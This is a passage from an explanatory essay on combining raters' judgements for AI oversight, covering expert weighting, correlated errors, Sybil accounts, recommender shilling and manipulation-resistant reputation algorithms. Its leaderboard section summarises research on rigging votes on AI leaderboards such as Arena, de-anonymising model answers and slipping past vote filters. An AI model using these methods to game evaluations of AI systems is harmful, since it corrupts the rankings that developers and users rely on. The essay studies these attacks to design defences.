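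Not knowing the raters' accuracy has a similar effect. Berend and Kontorovich consider systems with only a few past answers from each rater, perhaps just one. The formula would give infinite weight to anyone who had been right every time so far. They analyse a more cautious rule that weights each rater by observed accuracy minus 1/2, so no weight can exceed 0.5. If the expert's observed accuracy were 95% and each ordinary rater's were 60%, five ordinary raters could outvote the expert. Berend and Kontorovich note that this rule can't exploit a single highly competent expert as the optimal rule does.

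Confidence is a poor substitute for a record of accuracy. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, paired people's answers and always took the more confident one. This beat the better member of the pair when most people were right but did worse when most people were wrong, because confidence reflected how widely others shared an answer. So when a minority is correct, the mistaken majority is likely to be confident.

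How often a rater agrees with others is more useful, but it counts against dissenters. *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (2019) found that people whose decisions resembled other people's tended to be more accurate in breast and skin cancer diagnosis, geopolitical forecasting and general knowledge. Without some other sign of expertise, a rater who constantly dissents is therefore more likely to be a poor rater than an unrecognised expert.

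Equal votes can also work very well among people with similar training. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) combined several radiologists' independent judgements of each mammogram, and the combined judgements outperformed the best single radiologist. The benefit depends on the mix of skill. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, a study of spine images, cites earlier work on visual perception in which groups with large differences in skill did worse than their best member. Two pharmacists among nine untrained raters would form such a group.

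### Why a large majority can be weak evidence

All these weights assume that raters err independently, which they rarely do. Secret voting doesn't fix this, because raters who never speak to each other may still have read the same misleading web page or learned the same rule of thumb. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that this problem affects jurors, and often expert panels, because they all judge the same evidence. Adding jurors doesn't help if that evidence is misleading.

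In the extreme case, all nine raters who approved the painkiller answer relied on the same source, which is right 60% of the time. Their nine votes then contain no more information than one, so their combined weight falls from 3.65 to 0.41, and a single pharmacist would outweigh them.

Errors usually overlap only in part. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate what happens then. They studied groups of language models, but the mathematics applies to any raters who fit their assumptions. Each rater has a hidden score for each question, made up of a part that all raters share and a part of their own, and errs when the score is too low. If every rater has accuracy α and any two raters' scores have correlation ρ, the error rate of an unlimited number of raters falls only to

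Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below x. For raters who are 80% accurate with a correlation of 0.5, this is about 12%. For raters who are 60% accurate, it is about 36%.

If their errors were independent, a majority vote of about 65 raters who are each 60% accurate would match the expert's 95%. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, no number of raters would come close. The majority may still be worth following when no expert is available. Under the more realistic assumptions of Dietrich and Spiekermann's (2012) jury theorem, large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups.

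Dissenters can share errors too. If both pharmacists consulted the same outdated table, they count as little more than one source. A system needs to account for how many separate sources of information each side has, which a vote count doesn't show.

### When heeding dissent pays

If leaving a dangerous answer online would do far more harm than withdrawing a good one, a company should sometimes withdraw an answer even when the dissenters are probably wrong.

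Let q be the probability that an alarm is right, L the cost of missing a real defect and C the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting pays when q × L is greater than (1 − q) × C, or equivalently when

L/C > (1 − q)/q.

In an invented example, small groups of raters raise 56 alarms in a year about answers that the majority approved. Of these, 16 are right, 30 are honest mistakes and 10 are attacks. If the company can't tell them apart and acts on all 56, it catches 16 defects and withdraws 40 good answers. This is worthwhile only if a missed defect does more than 40/16, or 2.5, times as much harm as a false alarm. For medical advice, the company should probably still act on every alarm, even though the majority was right in 71% of these disputes.

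Knowing more about the dissenters changes the threshold a great deal. In the nine-to-two split, if all the raters are independent and 60% accurate, acting on the two dissenters' report is justified only when a missed defect would do at least 17 times as much harm as a false alarm. If the two are pharmacists with 95% accuracy, acting is justified even when a missed defect would do only about a ninth as much harm as a false alarm.

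The threshold also shifts once attackers learn that the company heeds alarms, because they can then use an alarm to remove a rival's good answer. In the table, the number of attacks varies while the 16 correct alarms and 30 honest mistakes stay fixed.

| Attacks | Share of alarms that are right | How many times more a missed defect must cost than a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 1.9 |
| 10 | 29% | 2.5 |
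| 50 | 17% | 5 |
| 130 | 9% | 10 |

A company that tests its alarm system before giving alarms any effect may see results like those in the top row and conclude that dissenters are fairly reliable. Their reliability will fall once alarms have an effect, because nobody had a reason to attack during the test. Attackers will also choose the targets where a false alarm does the most damage. If each of the original 10 attacks does three times the damage of an ordinary false alarm, the threshold rises from 2.5 to 3.75.

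Attackers who want a dangerous answer to stay online can use the same arithmetic in reverse. Suppose a missed defect is four times as bad as a false alarm. The company should then act on alarms if there are 10 attacks, but if there are 50, it should ignore all the alarms, including the 16 that are correct.

Heeding dissent is easier to justify when the response costs less, and checking an alarm usually costs far less than withdrawing a good answer. If an expert can reliably check each alarm before the company withdraws anything, 56 checks catch 16 defects. The checks are worthwhile if a missed defect costs more than 3.5 times as much as a check, or more than 6 times as much if there are 50 attacks.

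### How often dissenting experts prove right

The rule depends on q, but there is little evidence on how often dissenting experts are right. The best figures come from breast cancer screening, where two radiologists often read each mammogram independently and further tests can show who was right.

*Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) covered 487,118 women in Norway's national screening programme. Two radiologists checked each woman's images, and if either saw anything suspicious, they discussed the case and decided whether to call her back for tests. Doctors then found cancer in 697 (1.9%) of the 35,818 cases that only one radiologist had flagged, and in 16% of those that both had flagged.

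Calling back every woman with a lone alarm would therefore be worthwhile only if a missed cancer were at least about 50 times as bad as a needless recall. But if the radiologists had ignored lone alarms, they would have missed 23% of the cancers the screening found. Discussing the cases lowered the threshold to about 12, because the radiologists called back about a quarter of the women with lone alarms, and 7.9% of those called back had cancer.

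The 1.9% figure is probably a little too low, because some of the alarms dismissed after discussion may have been right. Among the women sent home after a lone alarm, 97 received a cancer diagnosis before their next screening and 243 at that screening. Counting all 340 as correct alarms raises the figure to 2.9%, though some of these cancers may not have been visible earlier.

Smaller studies give a wide range of results. *Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011) covers a service around Coventry in England, and *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024) covers a unit in Northern Ireland. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, the lone alarms are cases in which only the second radiologist called the woman back.

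| Study | Lone alarms | Cancers found | Share right | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martiniussen and colleagues | 35,818 | 697 | 1.9% | 50 |
| Garnett | 5,635 | 128 | 2.3% | 43 |
| Robinson and Johnston | 815 | 40 | 4.9% | 19 |
| *Impact of the second reader* | 612 | 82 | 13.4% | 6.5 |

The last figure may be highest because a flag from a single reader led to a recall there, which gives radiologists a reason to flag fewer doubtful cases. In Norway, a score of "probably benign" was enough to start a discussion. The share of detected cancers that only one reader flagged varies just as much. It was 3.6% in Garnett's audit and 8.5% in a London audit, *Audit of screening-detected breast cancers with discordant interpretations on double-read screening mammography* (Batohi, Rahim and colleagues, 2013).

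These numbers don't carry over directly to AI oversight. When two radiologists disagree, neither is in the minority. Cancer is also rare among the women screened, so most alarms of any kind are false. And nobody in these studies was trying to corrupt the result.

Formal dissent inside organisations is closer to what an AI company would face, but the evidence on it is even weaker. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets employees challenge its established positions by filing a "differing professional opinion". A review by the agency, NRC (2014), counted 28 filings since 2004 and 24 decisions. Seven of the nine dissenters who answered a survey thought the process had added value to the final decision, but the review does not report how many of the 28 were right.

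Even a complete count of rulings might not answer the question. NRC (2006) describes the first two cases the agency closed after revising the process in 2004. Both led to improvements, although in one the review panel concluded that the staff's original work had been appropriate. An agency official quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* considered many of the issues dissenters raise "not all that safety significant".

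Lochbaum (2017), in *NRC's Decision Making*, describes a contrasting case. After an emergency generator exploded at the Palo Verde nuclear plant, the agency allowed a reactor to run for up to 62 days with only one of its two emergency generators. Troy Pruett, a senior official, objected that this broke with the agency's rules and practice. Management chose three of the review panel's four members. The panel found that staff had not strictly followed the guidance and that the agency had refused a similar request from another plant, but a majority still backed the approval.

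Lochbaum, a critic of the agency, thinks Pruett was plainly right, but a tally of official rulings would count Pruett as wrong. In breast screening, a biopsy shows whether the dissenter was right, but here the organisation Pruett challenged also decided whether he was right.

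## How rating systems have been attacked

The calculations so far assumed a fixed number of dishonest raters. On an open website, one person can run any number of fake accounts, called Sybil accounts, so a rule that tolerates five bad reports out of eleven may fail against a single attacker.

### Sybil accounts

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) gave this problem its name. It studies networks of computers that communicate only through messages, with no trusted authority to confirm that each identity belongs to a different participant. In such a network, two identities can prove they are distinct only by doing something that one participant couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time an ordinary computer needs for one. An attacker with six times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass this test under six identities. Those six identities would control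 the median rating if there were only five honest raters.

Even that limit on fake identities disappears if the system tests newcomers one at a time, because the attacker can reuse the same computers for each new identity. Similarly, if three existing members must vouch for each newcomer, an attacker who gets three accounts accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. Douceur concluded that without a trusted authority, a system can exclude fake identities only if all participants have nearly equal resources and everyone tests everyone else at the same time, which no large system can arrange.

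A site may rely on such an authority implicitly. For example, a site that allows one account per phone number depends on phone companies to make extra numbers expensive. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offers no way to ensure that an authority gives each person only one identity. In practice, identity checks make fake accounts more expensive but not impossible. If each attacker can afford ten accounts and everyone else has one, attackers hold half of all accounts when they make up only one in eleven people.

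### Attacks on recommender systems

Most attackers want to raise an item's ratings or lower a competitor's. Either attack works better if their accounts rate everything else as an ordinary person would, because the system then treats them as typical users. Where a system rewards good behaviour, attackers can also build up a good record first. Yu et al. (2008) warn in *SybilGuard* that such accounts can then do harm that far outweighs their earlier good behaviour.

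*Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Yan and Van Roy, 2009) reports an early incident in which someone manipulated Amazon's recommendations so that people who viewed a well-known evangelist's spiritual guide were shown a sex manual for gay men.

In 2004, Lam and Riedl's *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* used a large set of film ratings to examine four factors that might affect whether such attacks succeed: the site's algorithm, whether it displays predicted ratings or a list of recommendations, how easily its operator can detect an attack, and which items the attacker chooses. According to the lecture slides *Properties of shilling*, items with few or very mixed ratings are easier to manipulate. In *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, Mobasher, Burke and colleagues attributed most of the systems' weakness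 to their openness, since anyone can submit ratings and the operator can't readily tell an attacker from an ordinary user.

Many commercial systems have used *nearest-neighbour* methods, which find past users whose ratings resemble yours and predict that you will like what they liked. Yan and Van Roy showed that these methods are much easier to manipulate than a class they call *linear*. A linear method's prediction is a weighted mix of the prediction it would make from honest users alone and the one it would make from the fake profiles alone. Each time you rate something, the weight shifts towards whichever of the two predicted your rating better, so the fake profiles gradually lose influence even though the method doesn't identify them.

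Nearest-neighbour methods lack this correction. A fake profile that copies ordinary tastes can remain among your neighbours even after contributing to bad predictions, while honest users can drop out because they disagreed with you about something else.

For linear methods, Yan and Van Roy proved that

distortion ≤ (1/n) × ln(1/(1 − r)),

where r is the share of profiles that are fake and n is the number of products you have already rated. Distortion here is the average *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far the predicted probabilities move. The typical change in a predicted rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most the square root of half the distortion. With 10% fake profiles and 21 rated products, that is about 0.05. If half the profiles were fake, you would need to rate about 139 products to get the same protection.

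The bound holds whatever the attackers do, even if they coordinate and know every honest rating. However, it applies to the average over all the products you rate, and an attacker may care about only one. With 10% fake profiles, the formula would allow a typical change of 0.23 for a single product if no other predictions changed.

Yan and Van Roy also added fake profiles to real Netflix ratings. Two robust methods stayed within the bound, while the nearest-neighbour method far exceeded it. All three made reasonably accurate predictions, so robustness did not obviously reduce accuracy.

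This is encouraging for people with unusual tastes, since a linear method doesn't discard them as outliers. But the method works because your own later ratings show whose opinions are useful to you. When eleven raters judge one answer about a painkiller dose, there is no such check unless someone later finds out whether the dose was safe.

### How popularity magnifies a few false ratings

A false rating can do more damage than its share of the average suggests if it also changes which items people look at next. *Hijacking online reviews* (Fujisaki and Yang, 2026) simulated a site with 50 items of varying quality. Honest reviewers gave one to five stars with some random error and preferred to review items that already had high averages.

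A single attacker then used one of two strategies. In the broad attack, the attacker rated many items, pushing bad ones up and good ones down. In the sparse attack, the attacker gave only two ratings, the highest score to the worst item and the lowest score to the best.

Fujisaki and Yang report that the sparse attack did more harm than the broad one. The broad attack changed so many average ratings that the differences between items shrank, which left smaller differences for popularity to amplify. The sparse attack's two targeted ratings left most of the ranking intact but moved two items to positions where the site's own feedback amplified the change. As a result, the bad item got undeserved attention and few people looked at the good one.

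The paper states this comparison without showing the data, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the paper's other results. The feedback itself has better support, since Fujisaki and Yang cite a randomised experiment by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) in which tiny changes to early ratings had large effects later.

In the simulation, the two false ratings did the most damage when items had no earlier reviews. With two honest reviews per item the damage was much smaller, and with five or ten it was close to negligible. The damage also fell when some reviewers deliberately looked at low-rated items, and most of this benefit appeared once 10% of reviewers did so. These reviewers were better at stopping the bad item from rising than at restoring the good one.

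Fujisaki and Yang suggest that sites could ignore popularity until an item has enough honest reviews. That would make early attacks less effective, but it would also delay warnings from honest reviewers. If a pharmacist is the first to review a dangerous product and gives it one star, the same popularity feedback that helps attackers would steer other people away from it.

### Votes on AI leaderboards

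A high rank on Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, brings publicity and customers to the model's developer. The site counts only votes cast while the models are unnamed, so an attacker first has to work out which model wrote which answer.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, built a simple classifier that could recognise a chosen model's answers about 95% of the time. They used records of real votes to simulate an attacker who votes for that model whenever it appears. Moving a model by one place usually took fewer than 1,000 votes. Because any given model appears rarely, the attacker had to submit many more prompts than votes. Lifting the second-placed model to first, for example, took 696 votes but about 45,000 prompts.

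Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that an attacker can improve a target model's ranking by rigging votes between other models. The Bradley-Terry formula estimates all the models' scores together, so these votes also affect the target's position. If a close rival loses to a weak model, for example, the rival's score falls. An attacker who can recognise all the models can therefore use every vote. The more recent *InterPol* (2026) also counts votes against higher-ranked competitors. Taking a model from fifth place to first required 45,800 prompts without these votes and 22,200 with them.

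Careless voters can distort a ranking too. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, replaced 10% of the votes in an Arena dataset with random ones, and two of the three models they tracked moved by five places.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested false votes and two attacks that work without them. One adds extra models to the leaderboard. Bradley-Terry scores reward a model for beating many opponents, so a developer gains if the added models usually lose to its own model but beat its rival. The other is to ask questions that suit a particular model and then vote honestly. One model rose from 33rd to 18th place when the added prompts were all in Hungarian. Each of these attacks raised some models by as many as 15 places, and together they raised one by 45.

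The table compares the attacks that use false votes.

| Study | Votes in the dataset | Attacker's votes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Nasr and colleagues | 1.7 million | 696 | From second place to first |
| Huang, Nasr and colleagues | 1.7 million | 3,127 | From fifth place to first |
| Huang, Nasr and colleagues | 1.7 million | 381 | From 129th place to 125th |
| Min and colleagues | 1.7 million | 20,000 | Up about ten places on average |
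| Zhao and colleagues | 55,000 | 10% of all votes | Up at least four places |
| Fleisig and colleagues | 100,000 | Under 2,000 | Up two or three places |
| Fleisig and colleagues | 100,000 | Up to 10,000 | Up as many as 20 places |

These are all simulations, so they show what an attack could achieve, not how often anyone tries one. Arena said in early 2025 that it knew of no attempt to manipulate its rankings. But the live site's bot checks could be bypassed. Zhao and colleagues got 100 automated prompts through them in October 2024, voting only for ties to avoid distorting the results.

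Larger leaderboards are harder to manipulate, but only in proportion to their size. Arena's main text ranking now has more than 5 million votes. If the 2,000 votes needed in Fleisig and colleagues' dataset scale proportionally, moving a typical model two or three places in Arena's ranking would take about 100,000 votes. New models are easier targets because they have few votes and the site tends to show them more often.

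### What the defences cost honest raters

Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimated that an attack on an undefended leaderboard would cost about $440, nearly all of it for training the classifier. They worked with Arena on ways to raise that cost. For instance, if the site discounted votes on prompts that someone had already used, each new prompt would cost an attacker about $2.20, and the 45,000 prompts needed to reach first place would cost about $99,000. But this would also discount the votes of honest visitors who ask common questions.

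Limits on how often each account can vote have a similar side effect. Huang, Nasr and colleagues mention the option of setting the limit at the median honest user's level of activity. By definition, this would restrict up to half of honest users.

Requiring people to log in makes fake accounts more expensive, and most honest users already have an email address or phone number. But Huang, Nasr and colleagues expect some people to use the site differently once they are no longer anonymous. Yan and Van Roy warn that on sites that don't handle payments, identity checks would intrude on privacy and drive users away. The users who leave are unlikely to be a random sample, since an employee who thinks their company's product is unsafe has more reason to stay anonymous than a satisfied customer does.

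**Filters that flag unusual users.** Huang, Nasr and colleagues also tested a filter that compares each user's votes with the pattern expected from honest users. They set it to flag a user if fewer than 1% of honest users would look at least as unusual, so it wrongly flags about 1% of honest users. If 100 of a site's 100,000 voters are attackers and the filter catches them all, it also flags about 1,000 honest voters, so about 91% of the people flagged are honest.

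The 1% figure also depends on honest users having similar preferences. People who consistently disagree with the majority will trigger the filter more often, whether they are experts or just have unusual tastes.

Attackers can adapt to the filter. Min and colleagues found that when an attacker cast about 20% of votes the way ordinary users would, the filter's detection rate fell to 20% and the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. Honest dissenters have no reason to disguise their votes, so the filter may catch them more reliably than it catches attackers. Huang, Nasr and colleagues found that a site could expose imitators by publishing slightly inaccurate scores and watching for users who copy the errors. Larger errors make this work better, but they also make the published ranking less reliable for everyone else.

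**Filters for unusual votes.** Min and colleagues tested a rule that discards every new vote for model B over model A if past votes imply that A beats B more than 70% of the time. This reduced the attack's gain from about ten places to six or seven.

Min and colleagues don't report how many honest votes the rule removed, but the share can be roughly estimated from the rule's definition. If honest users prefer A 75% of the time, the rule deletes the other 25% of their votes on that pair, and A appears to win every new contest. For pairs just above the threshold, the rule deletes nearly 30%. If the earlier estimate was wrong and B is better, the rule deletes the votes that would correct it.

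Agreement between raters is also an unreliable way to tell good votes from bad ones. Zhao and colleagues asked four motivated computer science students to compare answers to open-ended questions, with clear guidelines and unlimited time. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their highest score on any comparison was 0.27, and several scores were below zero. A filter that removed people for disagreeing would have removed careful raters. Zhao and colleagues think it may work better to compare users' overall rankings of the models, or to ask voters for their reasons.

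Deleting or reversing a few votes can change who comes first. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing the right 0.003% of votes, or about two, changed the top model on Chatbot Arena. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, changed the top model by reversing three votes out of 57,477. Random changes barely affected the ranking. The top models' scores were very close, so these results are better evidence that first place means little than that a few votes can badly distort the scores. Still, an operator who deletes a few odd-looking votes may be deciding the winner without realising it.

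A site can reduce this problem by changing the order of two models only when the gap between them is statistically clear. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that changing the ranking then took 13 times as many altered votes on average. A new model that is slightly better also has to collect more votes before the ranking shows it.

Fleisig and colleagues tried giving less weight to wins by models that do badly overall. With this change, the largest gain from adding extra models fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

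No vote filter can stop the attack using well-chosen questions, because the votes are honest. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping prompts, for example by language, and giving each group equal weight. A flood of Hungarian prompts would then count no more than any other group of prompts. If the flood came from real Hungarian speakers who had started using the site, each of their votes would also count for less.

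## Influence earned through a track record

Filters that flag unusual votes catch honest dissenters along with attackers. If the truth about each item eventually becomes known, a system can instead judge raters by whether they were right. A pharmacist who keeps warning about doses that prove dangerous would gain influence, and an attacker who keeps marking down good answers would lose it. The hard part is deciding how much influence to give raters before they have a record.

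### How the Influence Limiter works

Resnick and Sami (2007), in *The influence limiter*, proposed an algorithm for recommender systems that starts every rater with almost no influence. It predicts how one particular user, the target, will rate an item, and it works in four steps:

1. Ratings arrive one at a time, and the system records how much each one changes the prediction.
2. When the target later rates the item, the system calculates whether each change made the prediction more or less accurate.
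3. It adds any improvement to that rater's running total and subtracts any damage.
4. On the next item, it shrinks the rater's influence so that the worst damage the new rating could do is no more than the running total plus a small allowance, c/n.

The idea comes from prediction markets, where traders profit by moving a price toward the eventual outcome. A rater who repeats what others have said leaves the prediction unchanged and earns nothing.

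These limits make the system *(n, c)-robust*, meaning that n fake accounts can add at most c to its total error. No account can do more than c/n of damage beyond the good it has already done, so the net damage from n accounts is at most n × c/n = c. Resnick and Sami make some mild technical assumptions about how attackers behave, but none about how many raters are honest.

Suppose c is 1 and n is 1,000, so each account starts with an allowance of 0.001. The system predicts the probability that an AI answer about medicine is safe, and its error is the squared distance from the truth (1 for safe, 0 for unsafe). A series of dangerous answers comes in. Each time, the other raters bring the prediction to 0.9, and a pharmacist's warning would lower it to 0.3 if given full weight.

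If the first answer were safe, lowering the prediction from 0.9 to 0.895 would raise the squared error from 0.010 to 0.011. That increase would use up the allowance, so the first warning cannot lower the prediction any further. When the answer proves dangerous, the change instead reduces the error by almost 0.009, and the pharmacist's credit (the allowance plus the running total) grows nearly tenfold.

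| Warning | Credit beforehand | Prediction after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.001 | 0.895 |
| Second | 0.010 | 0.86 |
| Third | 0.081 | 0.70 |
| Fourth | 0.404 | 0.36 |

A company that withholds answers with a prediction below 0.5 would publish the first three dangerous answers and withhold the fourth. With a fixed cap of 0.001 per item, the pharmacist could never have lowered a prediction below 0.895. The Limiter can allow a rater more influence because it limits the rater's net damage over time rather than the damage on each item.

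Basing influence on a track record also rewards correct dissent far more than correct agreement. A fully trusted pharmacist who lowers the prediction for a dangerous answer from 0.9 to 0.3 reduces the squared error by 0.72, while a rater who raises the prediction for a safe answer from 0.9 to 0.92 reduces it by less than 0.004. Since raters gain influence only by making predictions more accurate, those who want the most influence should rate honestly.

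The example is favorable because the pharmacist is never wrong and stakes all the available credit each time. A single mistaken warning early on would wipe out that credit. A practical system would risk only part of it. If it risked half, the pharmacist would still have some credit after a mistake, but credit would at first grow about 5.5-fold with each correct warning instead of nearly tenfold.

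### What the protection costs

In the example, limiting the first four warnings added about 1.8 to the system's total squared error, compared with trusting the pharmacist from the start. If the system guarded against a million fake accounts instead of a thousand, the starting allowance would be 0.000001. The pharmacist would then need six correct warnings instead of three before a warning could stop an answer, and the total added error would be just under 4.

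Resnick and Sami proved that this pattern is general. However many items an honest rater judges, the total information the Limiter discards from that person's ratings is at most a fixed multiple of log(n/c). With c = 1, the natural logarithm is 6.9 for a thousand fake accounts and 13.8 for a million, so guarding against a million accounts instead of a thousand only doubles the bound.

A cleverer algorithm can't do fundamentally better. Resnick and Sami (2008) proved in *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems* that any (n, c)-robust system must, in the worst case, discard at least order log(n/c) units of information from each genuine rater. The two results differ by a constant factor, so they establish how the loss grows but not its exact size.

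In the proof, the attacker's accounts guess at random. On yes-or-no questions, a guesser has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row. Among a thousand guessers, about one will do so, and its record will look just like an expert's. Among a million, about one will be right twenty times in a row. To limit the damage from lucky guessers, a system therefore has to restrict real experts' influence until their records are longer than luck could easily produce.

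Because the logarithm grows without limit as n does, a system that resists an unlimited number of fake accounts must discard everything that genuine raters report. Track records can reduce the harm from fake accounts, but something else has to limit how many there are.

*DSybil*, by Yu, Shi and colleagues, describes a system that seems to escape this result. It tolerates an unlimited number of fake accounts over time, as long as no more than M of them vote on any one item. The system recommends items such as news stories, and every account starts with zero trust. DSybil can recommend an item if its voters have enough combined trust. If no item qualifies, it picks one at random.

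When the user likes a randomly picked item, DSybil divides a small starting amount of trust among the item's voters who have none, then doubles the trust of all its voters. When the user dislikes any recommended item, DSybil halves the trust of that item's voters. The expected number of bad recommendations is at most of order D log M, where D is the number of like-minded honest raters needed to cover a large share of the good items, such as 60%.

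Yu and colleagues tested DSybil on a year of data from the news site Digg. About 12% of its recommendations were bad even when each story had up to 10 billion fake voters and an average of 1,239 honest ones. If the user had been using DSybil for a month before the attack, about 4% were bad. To keep fake votes below 10 billion per story, the site would make each account solve a one-minute computing puzzle every week once voting became heavy. An attacker would then need about a million computers to reach that limit.

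DSybil counts only votes in favor of an item. Yu and colleagues prove that counting votes against items can't reduce the number of bad recommendations in their setting, where users want some good items but don't need to find them all, as on a news site. With this method, a pharmacist could vote for a better answer but couldn't warn about a dangerous one, so it doesn't fit a company that has to accept or reject every answer.

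### Attackers who build a good record first

Yu and colleagues explain why a trial period for new accounts fails to stop manipulation. If accounts have no influence until they have voted for, say, ten good items, attackers can cast ten accurate votes and then start cheating. Those ten votes help nobody, because the system ignores accounts on trial.

Attackers can also build a record easily by voting for items that are already popular. DSybil therefore gives voters no extra trust for backing a good item that already had enough trusted support, just as the Limiter gives no credit for a rating that doesn't change the prediction. In both systems, attackers have to contribute something useful before they can do much harm.

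This defense can hurt honest raters too. Fake accounts can support good items so that honest raters who support the same items never gain trust, which Yu and colleagues call a "choking attack". They conclude that any rule that withholds trust from fake accounts will sometimes withhold it from honest ones.

The Limiter's guarantee also treats all errors as equally important. Suppose an attacker earns a credit of 0.404 by giving three correct warnings about trivial mistakes. The attacker can then use it to raise the predicted safety of one dangerous answer from 0.3 to 0.70. The attacker has done no net damage by the Limiter's measure, but the company publishes the dangerous answer.

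A designer could weight each error by the harm it would cause, so that a good record on trivial items would give little influence over important ones. Honest experts would then need important cases to build a record. Weighting doesn't help if an attacker buys or steals an expert's account, because the account keeps the influence its previous owner earned.

Resnick and Sami's main caveat is that their guarantee covers only *immediate* damage. They measure how a rating changes the prediction when it arrives, but not how it affects later predictions after more ratings come in. Traders in a prediction market can also try to mislead later traders, but this is hard to do. The threat is worse in a recommender system, because an attacker who knows the algorithm can work out how a false rating will affect later predictions.

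In Fujisaki and Yang's simulated review site, for example, false ratings changed which items later visitors looked at. The Limiter would penalize the attacker for the first change in the prediction but not for the attention an item lost. If nobody then tries a good item that was falsely rated, the system may never detect the false rating.

### Learning which expert to follow

Researchers have also studied a more general problem called *learning from expert advice*. In each round, a system receives predictions from N raters, chooses an answer and then receives the correct one. It starts with no information about which raters are accurate.

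If one rater is never wrong, the system can follow the majority of the raters who have made no mistakes so far, and drop everyone who was wrong after each question. Each time the system errs, at least half of the remaining raters were wrong and are dropped, so with N raters it errs at most log₂N times. That is 3 times with eleven raters, 9 with a thousand and 19 with a million, even if all but one of the raters are attackers.

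Usually no rater is perfect, so the system reduces the weight of raters who err instead of dropping them. Its *regret* here is the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best single rater. In the standard version, it picks a rater at random in proportion to the weights, and its expected regret over T questions is at most

√(T × ln N / 2).

Over 1,000 questions, the bound is about 35 extra mistakes with eleven raters and 83 with a million, so fake accounts do limited damage in the long run. But over the first ten questions, the bound with a million raters is 8.3 extra mistakes, which guarantees very little.

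Regret combines two kinds of loss, the harm from believing false reports and the harm from ignoring true ones. Resnick and Sami separate them and limit the first before minimizing the second, because they expect attackers to give up if they can't do much damage. That reasoning is weaker when an attacker needs only one dangerous answer approved.

Christiano (2014), in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, studies users who decide whether to deal with each other, or with items such as films and restaurants. He measures regret as how far a group of honest users falls short of what they would gain by dealing only with each other and with the items that suit them. With his method, if each user has k interactions on average, each dishonest user adds at most order k^(2/3) to the honest users' total regret. No method can reduce this below order √k, because honest users need that much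 experience to identify a dishonest one.

This loss grows in proportion to the number of dishonest users, rather than to its logarithm. One likely reason is that an interaction tests only the two parties involved, while in the expert-advice problem one revealed answer tests all the raters.

| Method | What the bound limits | How it grows | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping raters after one error | Total mistakes | log₂N | One rater is never wrong |
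| Reducing the weights of raters who err | Mistakes beyond the best rater's | √(T ln N) | The truth comes out every time |
| Influence Limiter | Information lost from each honest rater | log(n/c) | The attacker has at most n accounts |
| DSybil | Bad recommendations | D log M | At most M fake votes on any item |
| Christiano's protocol | Honest users' total loss | N × k^(2/3) | The system can verify identities |

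Christiano's guarantee holds simultaneously for every group of honest users, including small groups with unusual tastes, even when most users are manipulators. A few people who trust the pharmacists could therefore get good results while everyone else ignored the warnings. But the protocol achieves this by letting users make different choices, whereas a company deciding whether to release a model needs one answer for everyone.

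### Experts without a record

All these guarantees allow mistakes at the start, which is when a correct minority may matter most. The pharmacist in the example had to be right three times before a fourth warning could stop a dangerous answer. If each case takes three months to settle and the next warning comes only after that, the pharmacist waits nine months. With protection against a million accounts, the wait is a year and a half.

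Raising the starting allowance would shorten the wait, but fake accounts would get the same allowance. In the example, a newcomer would need an allowance of about 0.24 for their first warning to lower the prediction from 0.9 to below 0.5. A thousand fake accounts could then do up to 240 units of damage instead of 1.

A rater's good record on one topic may not show that they are reliable on another. If a system keeps one record for all topics, a pharmacist with a good record on doses also gains influence over legal answers, and an attacker can build a record on the easiest topic and use it on the others. Keeping a separate record for each topic avoids this, but every rater then starts each new topic without a record.

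Keeping a separate record for each topic also gives every account a separate allowance on each one. With 20 topics and an allowance of c/n on each, n fake accounts could do total damage of 20c instead of the intended c. To keep the total at c, the designer would have to cut each allowance to c/(20n). With c = 1 and n = 1,000, the logarithm rises from ln(1,000) = 6.9 to ln(20,000) = 9.9, and an honest rater incurs that loss separately on each topic.

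Some questions never get settled. A dosing table can show that a dose was wrong, but it may take years to learn whether a model's odd behavior was an early sign of something serious, and a company that fixes the behavior may never find out. Under the Limiter, a rater who raises only such concerns never gets more influence than the starting allowance, however good their judgment.

The problem can be worse if the wrong person decides what counts as true. Suppose the company's own reviewers mistakenly rule that the first dangerous answer was safe. The system then records the pharmacist's correct warning as damage. If that warning had used the pharmacist's whole allowance of influence, the pharmacist has none left.

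### Estimating accuracy without knowing the answers

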